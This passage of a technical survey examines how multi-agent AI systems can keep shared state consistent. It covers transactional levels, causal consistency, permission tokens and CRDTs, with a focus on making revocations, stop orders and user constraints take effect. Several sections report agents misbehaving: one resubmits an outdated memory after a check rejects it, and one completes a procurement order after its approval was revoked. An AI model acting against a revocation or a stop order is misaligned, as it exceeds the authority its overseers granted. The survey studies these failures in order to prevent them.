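
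### Levels L0 to L4

The other four anomalies separate Khan's five levels, each of which keeps the protections of the levels before it.

| Level | What it additionally rules out | How Khan's design does this | What Khan tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | No protection | Live model sessions |
| L1 | Stale generation | Locks, or a check at commit that the data read has not changed | Live model sessions |
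| L2 | Causal cascade | The system records whose output each operation used, and aborts dependents along with their source | Scripted runs, and replays of live model sessions |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Effects take place in the order requested | Scripted runs, and real model requests with simulated tools |
| L4 | Phantom tool | The operation uses a fixed copy of the tool list, or the system checks the list again at commit | Scripted runs |

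The order of the levels is partly a matter of choice. The four protections could be added in 24 orders, and Khan put the tool list last because keeping it stable for a whole operation adds the most overhead. A platform that revokes permissions by removing tools might want that protection first. It should then check the list at commit rather than give each agent a fixed copy, because an agent with a fixed copy would keep using the removed tool.

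### Snapshots and validation

A snapshot can prevent an answer from mixing two versions of the data, but it does not prevent stale generation. Khan's snapshot condition requires every value an operation reads to equal the latest write before its read time. The flight agent satisfies this condition because 14 June was the correct date when it read the record. A model checker, a program that explores every state of a small model, found the same pattern with two agents and one record. One agent reads the empty record at time 0, the other writes to it at time 1, and the first commits at time 2 based on the empty value.

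Snapshot isolation, a common database guarantee, adds one check. If two overlapping transactions write the same record, only one may commit. This does not help here, because the flight agent writes a booking and the user writes a date. The operation's reads need protection as well, and Khan's L1 system provides it in four steps:

1. When the operation starts, the system notes the version of each record it reads.
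2. The model generates, and the system holds back the operation's writes.
3. At commit, the system compares the noted versions with the current ones.
4. If they all match, it applies the writes in the same atomic step. Otherwise it aborts the operation, and the agent can start again from fresh data.

If the data an operation read has not changed by the time it commits, the operation would have read the same values at the commit. It can therefore count as happening entirely at that moment, and the order of commits is a serial order of the operations. In the flight example, the version of the trip date no longer matches, so the booking never commits.

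Khan calls this method serializable snapshot isolation, but databases that use the name can be more permissive. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, describe PostgreSQL's version as aborting transactions whose dependencies form dangerous cycles. The canary run contains a cycle. The repair agent's list lacked the canary, so it must come before the release agent, but the release agent read the unrepaired image, so it must come before the repair agent. The flight booking contains no cycle, since it matches the serial order "book for 14 June, then change the date".

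Even strict serializability allows that order. The booking began before the change of date and ended after it, so neither preceded the other in real time. By the same reasoning, an agent could delete emails after the store had confirmed a revocation, and the history could still place the deletion first. Stopping revoked actions with a single order therefore requires more than serializability. Each step must take its place in the order at the moment it commits, which Khan's check enforces.

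The check also has to cover operations that write nothing to the store. Ordinary snapshot isolation skips them, and so did one of the systems Khan tested. In three sessions out of 100, a reporting agent wrote a support ticket twice, and a second agent read the first version and passed on its conclusion. The system never checked the second agent's reads because that agent wrote nothing. An agent that reads its permissions and then sends an email may also write nothing to the store, so skipping the check would let it act on a revoked permission.

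### What the pilot measured

Khan tested for stale generation with GPT-4o agents in AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent applications. There were three workloads, with 100 sessions each:

- Plan-execute: a planner writes a plan, and an executor then reads it and writes a result.
- Triage: a reporter writes a ticket, a second agent sets its priority, and an engineer reads both and writes a resolution.
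- Edit-review: an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either of them writes to it.

A second round of sessions compared an unprotected system with one that used locks and one that, only for operations that included writes, checked reads at commit. The table gives the share of sessions with stale generation.

| Workload | Pilot, unprotected | Second round, unprotected | With locks | With the partial check |
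|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-execute | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Triage | 35% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| Edit-review | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The rates at the two extremes follow from the design. Edit-review makes both agents read before either writes, which guarantees the anomaly. Plan-execute has the agents take turns, which almost rules it out. Only triage leaves the outcome open, and it is a single arrangement of three agents. Despite the zero rates for locks, the locking system silently dropped operations that could not obtain a lock, so a revocation written through it could have been lost.

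A less contrived test used six scenarios modelled on published templates for LangGraph and AutoGen. Stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions of the one scenario in which agents shared a workspace they could overwrite, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. Khan also found no stale generation in the 600 MAST runs. How much an agent system can gain from L1 therefore depends heavily on how its agents share state.

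Khan's model assumes that generation is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The proofs about detecting and preventing the anomalies do not need this assumption, but it matters when inferring from a stale read that the agent would have acted differently with fresh data. Khan tested that inference by giving agents the newer value and comparing their decisions. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33, but the editor's changed in none of 100, because the editor wrote its text without relying on what it had read. A check at commit would still have aborted the editor's work. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) avoids the assumption by constraining only the effects an agent commits, regardless of how the model arrived at them.

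To study causal cascades, Khan ran 200 sessions with each of three models. In each session, a planner wrote a plan for an ambiguous support ticket, an executor acted on it, and a supervisor decided whether to withdraw the plan. Supervisors running on Llama 3.2 withdrew 44.5 per cent of plans, those on GPT-4o mini 15.5 per cent, and those on Claude Haiku 4.5 none. Khan then replayed the 120 sessions with a withdrawn plan, both with and without L2 protection. The executor's result survived in all 120 sessions without the protection and in none with it.

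This outcome follows from the design too, because L2 removes any work whose recorded basis is gone. The test shows that the mechanism runs on real model output, but not how often cascades occur in practice. L2 cannot recall an email that the executor has already sent, so the system must delay such actions until their basis is secure.

There is less evidence for the top two levels. In 1,000 scripted runs for each, the anomaly occurred every time without protection and never with it, but Khan did not test either level in a live group of agents. The proofs for the levels also assume that operations inside the store run one at a time, and rely on the programming language's locks to ensure this.

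### What the 2026 designs commit

Several designs published in July and August 2026 apply transactions to agent state, but they differ in what a transaction covers. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) both protect an agent's memory. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) protects the set of prompts, models, policies and tools that a long workflow depends on. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the Transactional Continuity Kernel, which covers an agent's whole stored state, including memories, profiles and policies.

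| Design | What a commit puts in place | What the system checks first | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemTX, by Li and colleagues | Memory records, which can pass or fail individually | Evidence, expiry, conflicts with other records, and withdrawn sources | Links between memories that nobody recorded |
| MemTxn, by Cui and colleagues | A new version of a memory and the pointer that makes it current | Whether the cited source contains the wording | Protection against simultaneous writers |
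| SemIso, by Mozafari | A compatible set of versions, saved with the workflow | Declared compatibility between the versions | Shared writes and visible actions |
| Continuity Kernel, by He and Yu | State, authority, history, planned effects, outcome and a receipt, all together | That the state is still the one the proposal was based on, and that current authority allows the change | Outside actions, prompts and caches |

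The Continuity Kernel comes closest to a single order over all shared state. An agent's proposal names the exact version of the state it was based on. After all model calls, network requests and human decisions have finished, a short transaction checks that this version is still current. Any intervening change makes the proposal fail, so nobody has to list which data mattered, but unrelated changes also cause failures. The kernel checks each proposal against the authority that existed beforehand, so a proposal cannot grant itself the permission it needs. He and Yu checked about 2.8 million states of a small model of the protocol and found no violations. They note that a revocation takes strict effect only if it is part of the same order as the commits. If a remote service keeps the revocations, the kernel can guarantee only a limit on how out of date they are.

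SemIso makes the opposite choice about changed rules. In Mozafari's example, a compliance agent gathers evidence under one policy and pauses for human approval, and the operators publish a stricter policy while it waits. At the strongest level, Semantic Snapshot Isolation (abbreviated SSI, which also commonly stands for serializable snapshot isolation), the agent resumes under the old policy so that the whole report has one consistent basis. This may suit a report, but it would be a serious mistake for a revoked permission, because the system would keep the old permission in force by design. At a weaker level, Compatible Read, the agent can use new versions if they are compatible with the other resources.

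MemTxn mainly checks that memories are faithful to their sources. It accepts a new value only if the value's words appear in the same order in the cited passage. In a test by Cui and colleagues, this rule accepted all 60 correct memories and rejected all 179 that had been altered by inserting a negation, reordering words or substituting others. As stated, however, the rule would accept a memory that omits a negation from its source, because the words of "may delete drafts" all appear, in order, in "may not delete drafts". After a fault, MemTxn restores the complete set of current memories, so recovery does not leave a mixture of old and new.

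MemTX treats saving a memory and relying on it as separate events. New records start as drafts, and the system blocks irreversible tool calls while certain drafts are pending. If someone withdraws a record, the system also withdraws or sets aside whatever was derived from it. Li and colleagues scripted 90 tasks, 60 of them traps, and ran them with five models. MemTX completed 76 to 96 per cent, depending on the model, against 58 to 67 per cent for their reimplementation of Khan's design. They built the tasks around the faults that MemTX addresses, and Khan's design was not meant to judge whether two memories contradict each other. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the extra checks have an effect than that MemTX is generally safer.

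### The copy inside the model

The main objection to this approach is that the store is only part of the system. Once an agent reads a value, the value stays in the model's context, and the agent treats it as current in every later call until the harness rereads it or delivers a message about the change. Lyu and colleagues call this the stale-view gap, and it remains even when the store is linearizable.

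Supporters can reply that the agent's copy of the state need not be current if the system checks it before the agent's work takes effect. The agent may spend a minute reasoning from a withdrawn approval, but the check at commit discards the result. This is a good answer for changes inside the store, and Khan's proofs support it.

The case for a single order is weaker when effects cannot wait for the commit. An agent that sends a command to a Kubernetes cluster often needs to see the result before it can continue. If an agent deletes an email partway through an operation after its authority has been revoked, a check at the end comes too late to prevent the deletion. *Cordon* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the system collects outside effects, checks them together with the agent's authority and the history of its data, and releases only those it approves. An email can wait in such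 a queue, but when the agent needs a command's output for its next decision, the system has to check authority as each effect occurs.

The check also covers only the reads the system recorded. Suppose each user constraint is a separate record, and an agent reads all of them before it starts. If the user then adds "ask before deleting", none of the records the agent read has changed, so the check passes. The system has to check the list of constraints as well as its entries. In *When AI Agents Commit*, He and Yu propose a stricter guarantee, Cognitive Serializability, under which trusted software captures everything shown to the model. Database records, outside evidence, policies and observed permissions must all remain unchanged up to a common point, when the commit takes effect. This would catch a supplier's certificate that the issuer had revoked, even though the file was intact. Their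 prototype prevented every anomaly they injected in 28 test histories. The guarantee holds only if the services that can change those inputs also take part in the protocol.

If the system records every read and an agent has searched a whole repository, a new line in an irrelevant log file is enough to fail the check. Developers can exclude such files, but then they have to predict which data matters, which the single order was supposed to make unnecessary.

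A failed check does not guarantee that the agent will reconsider. Li and colleagues found this in a harder set of MemTX tests. An agent tried to save an outdated memory after someone else had saved a correction, and MemTX rightly rejected it. The agent then submitted the same memory in a new transaction. The new snapshot included the correction, so the memory no longer counted as late, and MemTX chose between the memory and the correction by the authority of their sources. With three of the five models, none of the systems tested kept the outdated memories out. Checking versions shows that an agent had access to current data, but the agent can still repeat its old conclusion.

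Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Corrected Memory* that an agent can break a rule even when its store holds the right information. For example, a procurement agent may receive notice that an approval has been revoked and complete the order anyway. In one experiment, they took 398 pairs of runs in which the agent met its duty in one run but not the other, and removed a piece of evidence from the logs, such as whether the agent had received a message or acted on it. In 328 pairs, the two runs became indistinguishable.

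CoAgent tries to update the model's copy while the agent is still working. When another agent changes something the model has read, CoAgent sends the model a message, and the model decides whether the change affects its plan and which actions to repeat. CoAgent reverses out-of-order writes using an undo step that each tool registers in advance. On ten workloads with frequent conflicts, Lyu and colleagues measured correctness within 5 per cent of running the agents one at a time, whereas agents without any coordination passed only 13 per cent of trials. But the guarantee depends on the model's judgment, and the inexpensive model they tested misjudged whether a message was relevant in 5 per cent of trials. That error is harmless if the agent dismisses a change to a log file, but an agent that dismisses a revocation keeps acting without permission. The check at commit should therefore stay in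 place for revocations and stop orders, even if the agent also receives messages.

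## The case for preserving cause and effect only

A single order fixes the sequence of every pair of operations, even unrelated ones. The argument for causal consistency is that agents rarely need this, because most dangerous reorderings involve a rule and a later message that relies on it. For example, a user writes "clean up my inbox" because "ask before deleting" is already in the conversation, or an owner adds a confidential file to a folder because a former colleague has just lost access to it. The danger in both cases is that a replica shows the second step without the first.

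Many other ordering faults follow the same pattern. Someone who answers "yes" has normally read the question, and someone who corrects a memory has normally seen the original. A store that delivers causes before effects prevents these faults and can leave unrelated operations in whatever order they arrive. Each replica can then answer reads and accept writes without waiting for distant replicas. Ahamad, Burns and colleagues noted in *Causal memory* (1991) that this kind of memory allows more operations to run at the same time than linearizable or sequentially consistent memory.

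### How a replica knows what to wait for

Lloyd, Freedman and colleagues (2011), in *Don't Settle for Eventual*, built a causally consistent store called COPS, which keeps a full copy of the data in each of several data centres. Clients read and write only their local copy. A small library on the client's side keeps a list, called the context, of the versions the client has recently read or written. Suppose a user in London writes a restriction and then a request, and the agent runs in Tokyo:

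1. London saves the restriction and returns its version number, which the library adds to the context.
2. The user sends the request, and the library attaches the context to it, so the request now carries the note "depends on version 1 of the restriction".
3. London saves and confirms the request at once, then queues it for Tokyo.
4. When the request reaches Tokyo, the machine that receives it asks the machine responsible for the restriction whether version 1 has arrived. If not, the reply comes only when it has.
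5. Tokyo then makes the request visible to the agent.

The agent never has to wait to read the conversation. Until the restriction arrives, it sees the conversation as it was before both messages. In tests by Lloyd and colleagues, operations took less than a millisecond.

The notes stay short because COPS checks only the nearest dependencies. If the restriction depended on an earlier message, Tokyo would not have shown the restriction without that message, so checking for the restriction covers both. After each write, the library clears the context and keeps only the new write, which depends on everything before it.

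Causal order does not specify an order for writes that do not depend on each other. If one administrator sets a spending limit of $50 while another sets it to $500, two replicas could keep different limits forever. COPS therefore requires all replicas to resolve such conflicts in the same way. By default the last writer wins, which gives every replica the same limit, but that limit may be $500.

### Tokens that travel with the client

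Holding back writes keeps each replica consistent, but a client can still move to a replica that lacks a write the client has already seen. The original design for session guarantees, from the Bayou project at Xerox PARC, solves this with version vectors, which hold one number per replica. If a replica's vector contains "London 7", that replica has received every write the London replica accepted up to 7 on London's counter.

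The client carries two vectors of its own, one for the writes it has made and one for the writes it has read. Together they act as a session token. A replica may serve the client only if each number in the replica's vector is at least as large as the client's. A client whose token contains "London 7, Tokyo 3" can use a replica at "London 7, Tokyo 4" but not one at "London 6, Tokyo 9", which lacks London's latest write. Each session guarantee needs a different check:

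| Guarantee | When the client checks the replica | Which of its vectors it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | Before reading | The one for writes it has made |
| Monotonic reads | Before reading | The one for writes it has read |
| Monotonic writes | Before writing | The one for writes it has made |
| Writes follow reads | Before writing | The one for writes it has read |

If no reachable replica passes the check, the client learns that the store cannot keep the guarantee, and an agent can then fail closed.

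In an agent system, the harness has to store the token because the model keeps nothing between calls. A harness that restarts after a crash with an empty token may accept a replica with older state than the one it used before, so it should save the token in the durable session log. The harness also needs a separate token for each conversation. If it used one token for a thousand users, each write would appear to depend on messages from all of them, and one delayed message could hold up everyone else's messages.

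Version vectors grow with the number of participants, and some protocols attach a whole matrix to each message. A sender can avoid this overhead by waiting for an acknowledgement of one message before sending the next, but this delays the recipient's work. *Can you keep a secret?* (Tong, Liittschwager and Kuper, 2026) describes a compromise that would suit agents. Suppose a user sends a restriction to an executor agent, then a task to a planner agent. Under this protocol, the planner receives the task immediately and can start its long job, but it can't send the plan on until the executor has acknowledged the restriction. Tong and colleagues tested general message-passing programs, not language models. To protect an agent's user with this protocol, the harness would have to treat every tool call with an outside effect as a message.

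### Reading a permission and a file together

Two separate reads can mislead an agent in a causally consistent store, just as they can in a linearizable one. Lloyd and colleagues give the example of Alice, who changes a photo album from public to "friends only" and then adds private photos. A program acting for Eve, a stranger, reads the old access list, which lets everyone in, and then reads the new album. Reading the album first doesn't help, because Alice may later delete the private photos and make the album public again. The program could then read the album while it still holds the private photos, and then the newer, public access list.

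An extended version of COPS solves this by reading both records in one operation. It fetches the latest version of each and checks their dependencies. If the album depends on a newer access list than the one it fetched, it fetches that newer version. This takes at most two rounds within the local data centre and no locks, but the store has to keep old versions and complete lists of dependencies.

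### The strongest guarantee without waiting

Causal consistency also has a mathematical argument in its favour. Mahajan, Alvisi and Dahlin (2011), in *Consistency, Availability, and Convergence*, proved that no guarantee stronger than a variant called real-time causal consistency is possible in a store that is both always available and one-way convergent. They also proved that such a store can provide this variant. The terms have precise meanings:

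- Always available: every read and write completes, whichever messages the network loses.
- One-way convergent: if one replica can send messages to another, the second eventually receives what it needs to bring the two into agreement. It then takes only messages in the other direction to finish the job.
- Real-time causal: the store is causally consistent and never places an operation before another that had already finished when it began.

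The convergence condition excludes trivial solutions. A store whose replicas never communicated could always answer requests, and it could satisfy very strict ordering rules because each client would see only its own writes.

The real-time condition matters when one device writes without having seen another device's write. Suppose a laptop saves a grant and, five minutes later, a phone that never loaded it saves a revocation. Plain causal consistency allows the store to place the revocation first, so the grant overrides it. Real-time causal consistency forbids this order. The store may still treat the writes as concurrent and return both, and the harness can then choose the revocation.

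Mahajan and colleagues' impossibility proof imagines someone who controls the network and the clocks. By choosing which messages arrive, this person can force an always-available, convergent store to produce any history that real-time causal consistency permits. A stronger guarantee would have to exclude at least one of these histories, so such a store cannot provide it. In one permitted history, an agent reads the conversation after the store has confirmed "stop" and does not see the "stop" message.

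The result assumes that messages can be delayed for any length of time, arrive out of order or disappear, and that clocks may run at different speeds. It also assumes that replicas may fail to send or receive messages but never send false ones. If a replica can send conflicting information to different peers, even a weakened form of causal consistency becomes impossible under the same two requirements. The theorem does not rule out guarantees that are neither stronger nor weaker than real-time causal consistency.

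Each node in this model issues its own operations and holds its own copy of the data. But if clients may have to switch replicas, Jepsen notes that a totally available system cannot provide causal consistency or read your writes, though it can still provide the other three session guarantees. *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* uses a network partition to explain why. If a user saves a restriction in London and can then reach only Tokyo, which has lost contact with London, Tokyo must either leave the user's next read unanswered or omit the restriction.

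### The new-enemy problem

Access lists and documents are often stored in separate systems, so neither system can hold back its own data until the other catches up. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handles this in the service of the same name, which stores permissions for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and hundreds of other products. It calls the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem.

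Suppose Alice shares a folder with Bob, and their company's AI assistant answers questions using any file the person asking is allowed to read. At 10:00 Alice removes Bob from the folder. At 10:01 she adds a document about planned redundancies. At 10:02 Bob asks the assistant what is new. The assistant finds the document and checks Bob's access at a replica that the removal has not reached. The replica returns the old access list, and the assistant summarises the document for Bob.

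Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp:

1. When Alice saves the document, the document service asks Zanzibar whether she may do so. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie whose timestamp is later than that of every earlier change to them.
2. The service saves the zookie and the document together in one atomic write.
3. When Bob asks his question, the assistant's harness sends the document's zookie with the access check.
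4. Zanzibar answers from a snapshot of the permissions at least as recent as the zookie. If the local replica is too old, it fetches newer data from another region.

The removal has an earlier timestamp than the zookie, and the snapshot is no older than the zookie, so the snapshot includes the removal. Zanzibar may choose any snapshot that meets this condition, which lets it answer most checks locally. During one week in December 2018, checks with a zookie more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as checks with a newer one. Half of the checks with older zookies took no more than about 3 milliseconds, even at the busiest times. Agents that react to new documents within seconds would probably need slower, non-local checks more often.

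The tokens work only because the underlying database gives stronger guarantees than causal consistency. Its timestamps must follow the order of cause and effect worldwide, even when users coordinate outside Zanzibar. Google's Spanner database provides this property, called external consistency, using a clock system called TrueTime. The database must also keep old versions and read all the groups and lists involved in a check as they stood at a single moment. Permission writes always require coordination between distant servers and are Zanzibar's slowest operation. Zanzibar is therefore good evidence that causal checks on reads can add little overhead, but not that a system can avoid coordination altogether.

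A zookie protects new content better than old content. A document that Alice saved last month has last month's zookie, so Zanzibar may check it against a snapshot from before Bob's removal. The removal also returns a zookie, and a check that includes that zookie will reflect the removal, but someone has to get it to the assistant's harness. If the assistant saves a summary of a document in its memory, it must also save the document's zookie, because a later check on the summary carries the same risk.

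### Plans based on corrected facts

Plans and summaries can also go out of date when the facts behind them change. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a planning agent that reads version 3 of a customer's requirement and saves a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, follows the plan, and ships the cancelled order.

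Causal consistency allows this. The plan depends on version 3, which reached the second agent's replica before the plan did, and nothing requires the cancellation to replace the plan. The useful information is the link from the plan to version 3. COPS uses such links to order writes, but its extended version deletes them once every replica has the data. Chen and colleagues keep them. For each fact that matters to an action, their system, PlanFence, compares three versions:

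- F, the version the plan was based on
- C, the version the acting agent holds
- H, the current version according to the fact's owner, the one agent or service allowed to change it

Memory is fresh if C = H, and the plan is current if F = H. In the shipping example, C and H are version 4 but F is version 3, so the memory is fresh but the plan is out of date.

Before an action the developer has marked for protection, PlanFence follows the links back from the plan, through intermediate steps such as a review of the requirement, to the facts the developer declared relevant. It then requests the current version of each fact from its owner and releases the action only if F, C and H match for every fact. If they differ, PlanFence fetches any newer facts and allows one new plan, which must pass the same check. A second mismatch or a missing link blocks the action. Since new versions of a fact do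 not change the plan's links, refreshing an agent's memory cannot hide a stale plan. Khan's L2 and MemTX follow links in the other direction, from a withdrawn source to the work that depends on it.

In 30 workflows without any check, three of the executing agents had an outdated requirement, but 28 plans were based on the original requirement. In 15 of those 28 runs, the executing agent had the revised requirement but still took the wrong action. Chen and colleagues defined this measure after seeing the runs, so they treat the result as a reason to run a controlled test.

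The controlled test used S-Bus, an existing system that checks whether the data an agent read has changed. When the same session had made the plan, S-Bus detected all 30 changes. When another agent had made the plan, S-Bus detected none, because the new agent had never read the old requirement. Once the researchers supplied the data versions the plan was based on, S-Bus again detected all 30. PlanFence detected 29 of 30 in each situation, with the remaining trial failing to start each time. S-Bus's check was therefore adequate, but it had lacked the record of what the other agent's plan depended on.

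Chen and colleagues also ran 30 live workflows with five agents and changed one requirement after planning. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly, as did a central service that kept the same links. A system that checked only whether memory was fresh acted on the stale plan every time. However, this system refreshed its memory only after the model had chosen its action, which makes the comparison less informative than it looks. In another variant, the executor refreshed its memory first and adapted its action in 28 runs, but an auditing agent with stale state undid the correct action, so none of the 30 runs succeeded.

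PlanFence depends on developers to record the links and declare which facts matter, and it misses changes to anything they leave out. Each action must also wait for the owners to reply, which gives up the availability that makes causal consistency attractive. On emulated mobile networks, the wait was between 143 and 237 milliseconds per action, however often the facts changed. When relevant facts changed twice a second and replanning took two seconds, PlanFence blocked all 30 trials. A fact can also change after the owners reply but before the action takes effect, which happened once in the live tests.

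### No deadline for delivery

Causal order ensures that an agent never sees an effect without its cause, but an agent that sees neither is also consistent. In the inbox example, the "stop" from the phone can therefore reach the agent arbitrarily late. Convergence guarantees only that it will arrive eventually if messages get through. A session token doesn't help, because a token that made the agent wait for "stop" would itself have to reach the agent in time.

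Holding back writes can even delay a stop order. If the phone loads the conversation before the user sends "stop", the order depends on the messages the phone has read. A replica that has received "stop" but lacks one of those messages hides the order until the missing message arrives. A platform could avoid this delay by sending stop orders without dependencies, because "stop" makes sense on its own, but it would then need another way to determine whether "stop" or "resume" came first.

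Causal consistency alone is therefore unsuitable for stop orders, for new operator rules that agents must obey at once, and for revocations that must take effect whether or not anything follows them. It is also unsuitable for shared budgets, because when two agents spend at the same time, neither transaction depends on the other, and the store may let both agents spend the same money.

### Causes outside the store

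A causally consistent store can preserve only the dependencies it tracks. Suppose Alice removes Bob from the folder and then phones Charlie to ask him to add the confidential document. Charlie's computer has not read the removal, so the store does not record his upload as depending on it, and a replica may show the document while still listing Bob as a reader. COPS excludes this case by assuming that all communication passes through the store.

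Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) treats such phone calls as a general problem and offers two remedies. The users can add the missing dependency themselves. For example, Alice could send Charlie a token that his computer attaches to the upload. Alternatively, the system can use physical clocks accurate enough that the later event always gets the later timestamp. Zanzibar takes the second approach, so its tokens would protect Charlie's document too.

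Agents add more of these hidden routes. An agent can email a supplier whose own agent then writes to the shared store, or pass on an instruction it read in a screenshot. Causal order alone is therefore unreliable for approvals given by phone or in a separate chat application, and for constraints that a user sets on one device and relies on from another. The same problem arises when an operator changes system instructions in a configuration system and then emails staff that the agents are safe to use. A staff member's first request depends on the new instructions, but the store has no record of that dependency.

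## The case for mergeable state, with coordination only where a rule needs it

Causal consistency does not specify how a store should combine writes that do not depend on each other, such as the two administrators' spending limits of $50 and $500. Supporters of mergeable state argue that developers should choose how to combine them by picking a suitable data type for each kind of state. Replicas can then accept writes immediately and combine their versions later. They have to coordinate only where a merge could break a rule, in which case an operation waits for messages from other replicas.

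Mergeable state can help safety as well as speed. A user who is offline on a train can still tell an agent on their laptop to ask before deleting, and the agent can obey immediately. A store that puts all writes in a single order has to refuse or delay that restriction until the laptop can reach the other replicas.

Conflicts of this kind already occur between coding agents. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, describes two instances of Anthropic's Claude Code that each created a database migration (a file of changes to a database's structure). Both numbered their file 267, and the second file silently overwrote the first. Meiklejohn, who spent years working on CRDTs, finds the problem familiar but leaves open how well the known solutions carry over to agents that hallucinate and lose context.

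### How a merge works

The possible states of a CRDT form a join-semilattice, a structure in which an operation called the join, written ⊔, combines any two states into one. Liittschwager, Castello and colleagues (2025), in *CRDT Emulation, Simulation, and Representation Independence*, give this definition for state-based CRDTs, whose replicas send each other their whole state. The join obeys three laws:

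- a ⊔ b = b ⊔ a, so it does not matter which state comes first.
- (a ⊔ b) ⊔ c = a ⊔ (b ⊔ c), so it does not matter which replicas merge first.
- a ⊔ a = a, so a repeated message does no harm.

The join also orders the states. If a ⊔ b = b, then b includes everything in a, written a ≤ b. An update may only move a replica upwards in this order. For sets, the join is the union, and moving up means gaining elements. For whole numbers, the join can be the larger of the two, so 3 ⊔ 5 = 5.

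Operation-based CRDTs send individual updates instead of whole states. Concurrent updates must have the same effect in either order, and the network usually has to deliver updates in causal order, so these types build on the guarantee in the previous section.

Preguiça (2018), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, defines the common types by what a replica returns once it knows a given set of updates:

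| Type | What it holds after a merge |
|---|---|
| Grow-only set | Every element that anyone has added |
| Last-writer-wins register | The one value with the latest timestamp |
| Multi-value register | Every value that no later writer has knowingly replaced |
| Add-wins set, also called an observed-remove set | Elements with an addition that no removal came after |
| Remove-wins set | Elements with an addition that came after every removal |
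| Counter | The number of increments minus the number of decrements |

In the two rows on removal, "after" refers to the happens-before order, so one update comes after another only if the replica that issued it had already received the other.

### Two constraints at once

Suppose an agent's list of constraints starts empty. A user adds "ask before deleting" at the London replica while a colleague adds "never email clients" at the Tokyo replica. If the list is a grow-only set, merging the replicas takes the union of their constraints, so the agent gets both.

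If the list is a last-writer-wins register, each person has written a complete new list with one entry. The merge keeps the list with the later timestamp and discards the other, so one constraint disappears without an error. A similar loss happens when agents rewrite a whole memory block in Letta. A multi-value register would return both lists, and the harness could then combine them.

A last-writer-wins register can keep the older of two writes, because it orders them by timestamp and a device's clock may be wrong. Suppose a laptop's clock is ten minutes fast. At 10:00 the user writes "delete newsletters without asking" on the laptop, which stamps it 10:10. At 10:05 the user writes "ask before deleting anything" on a phone with a correct clock. The laptop's timestamp is later, so the older permission replaces the newer restriction on every replica.

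This can happen even if the phone had displayed the laptop's rule before the user replaced it. Preguiça notes that hybrid logical clocks, which combine clock time with a logical counter, prevent this by giving each write a later timestamp than that of any write its replica has received. They do not help if the phone had not received the laptop's rule.

### A grant and a revocation

An agent has permission to delete files. An administrator in London revokes it, while an administrator in Tokyo, who has not seen the revocation, grants it again for a new project. Writing O for the set of known updates and ≺ for happens-before, Preguiça's two definitions give opposite results:

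- Add-wins: {e | add(e) ∈ O and no rmv(e) ∈ O has add(e) ≺ rmv(e)}. No revocation came after Tokyo's grant, so the agent may delete.
- Remove-wins: {e | add(e) ∈ O and every rmv(e) ∈ O has rmv(e) ≺ add(e)}. London's revocation did not come before Tokyo's grant, so the agent may not delete.

In the add-wins set described in *An optimized conflict-free replicated set* (2012), every addition gets a unique tag, and a removal lists the tags that have reached its replica. London's revocation lists the tag of the original grant. Tokyo's grant has a new tag that had not reached London, so it survives the merge. In the remove-wins set defined in *Remove-Win* (2019), a removal cancels every operation before it or concurrent with it, but someone who has seen the revocation can still grant the permission again.

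For permissions, remove-wins is the safer choice, because a mistaken revocation only means granting the permission again. Constraints need add-wins instead, because removing a constraint such as "ask before deleting" gives the agent more freedom. If one person removes that constraint while another adds it again, the constraint should stay. A developer who uses the same kind of set for both will resolve conflicts unsafely for one of them.

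Both types determine only what replicas hold after they merge. Until London's revocation reaches Tokyo, an agent that reads from Tokyo still has its permission.

### A budget of 100

Two agents share a $100 budget, and each reads from a different replica. Each checks that its replica shows enough money left, then spends $60. The replicas then merge their counters, and both show $120 spent. The counter has worked correctly, since it recorded every payment. A last-writer-wins register would have lost one of the updates and hidden the overspending.

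Escrow prevents this by dividing the budget in advance. Suppose London and Tokyo each hold the right to spend $50:

1. The London agent asks to spend $60. London holds only $50, so it cannot approve the payment alone.
2. London asks Tokyo for $10. Tokyo reduces its own share to $40 before London increases its share to $60.
3. London approves the payment.
4. The Tokyo agent asks to spend $60. Tokyo holds $40 and refuses.

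The shares always add up to at most $100 and no replica spends more than its share, so late messages cannot cause overspending. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) builds this into a CRDT called the Bounded Counter. In its example, a counter starts at 40 and must stay at 10 or above, so the replicas have 30 units to share out. The drawback is that one replica may need money that is in another's share. If London loses contact with Tokyo before step 2, London has to refuse the $60 payment even though nobody has spent anything.

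Agents that delegate work can also overspend a shared budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a budget of two payments. A coordinator allows workers A and B one payment each, and B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back its allowance and gives it to B, which makes another payment. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments on a budget of two.

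Zhu and Wang propose keeping a unit reserved while the result of a payment is uncertain. The system may release the unit only with proof that the payment did not and will not happen, so without that proof the unit stays unusable. Spending stayed within the budget in their tests with crashes, repeated messages and network partitions, but the tests did not use live language models.

They also prove, with the same kind of argument as the CAP theorem, that a unit of budget nobody owns cannot safely remain available on both sides of a partition. An agent platform therefore has to divide the budget beforehand or coordinate when an agent spends it.

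### What a replica can decide alone

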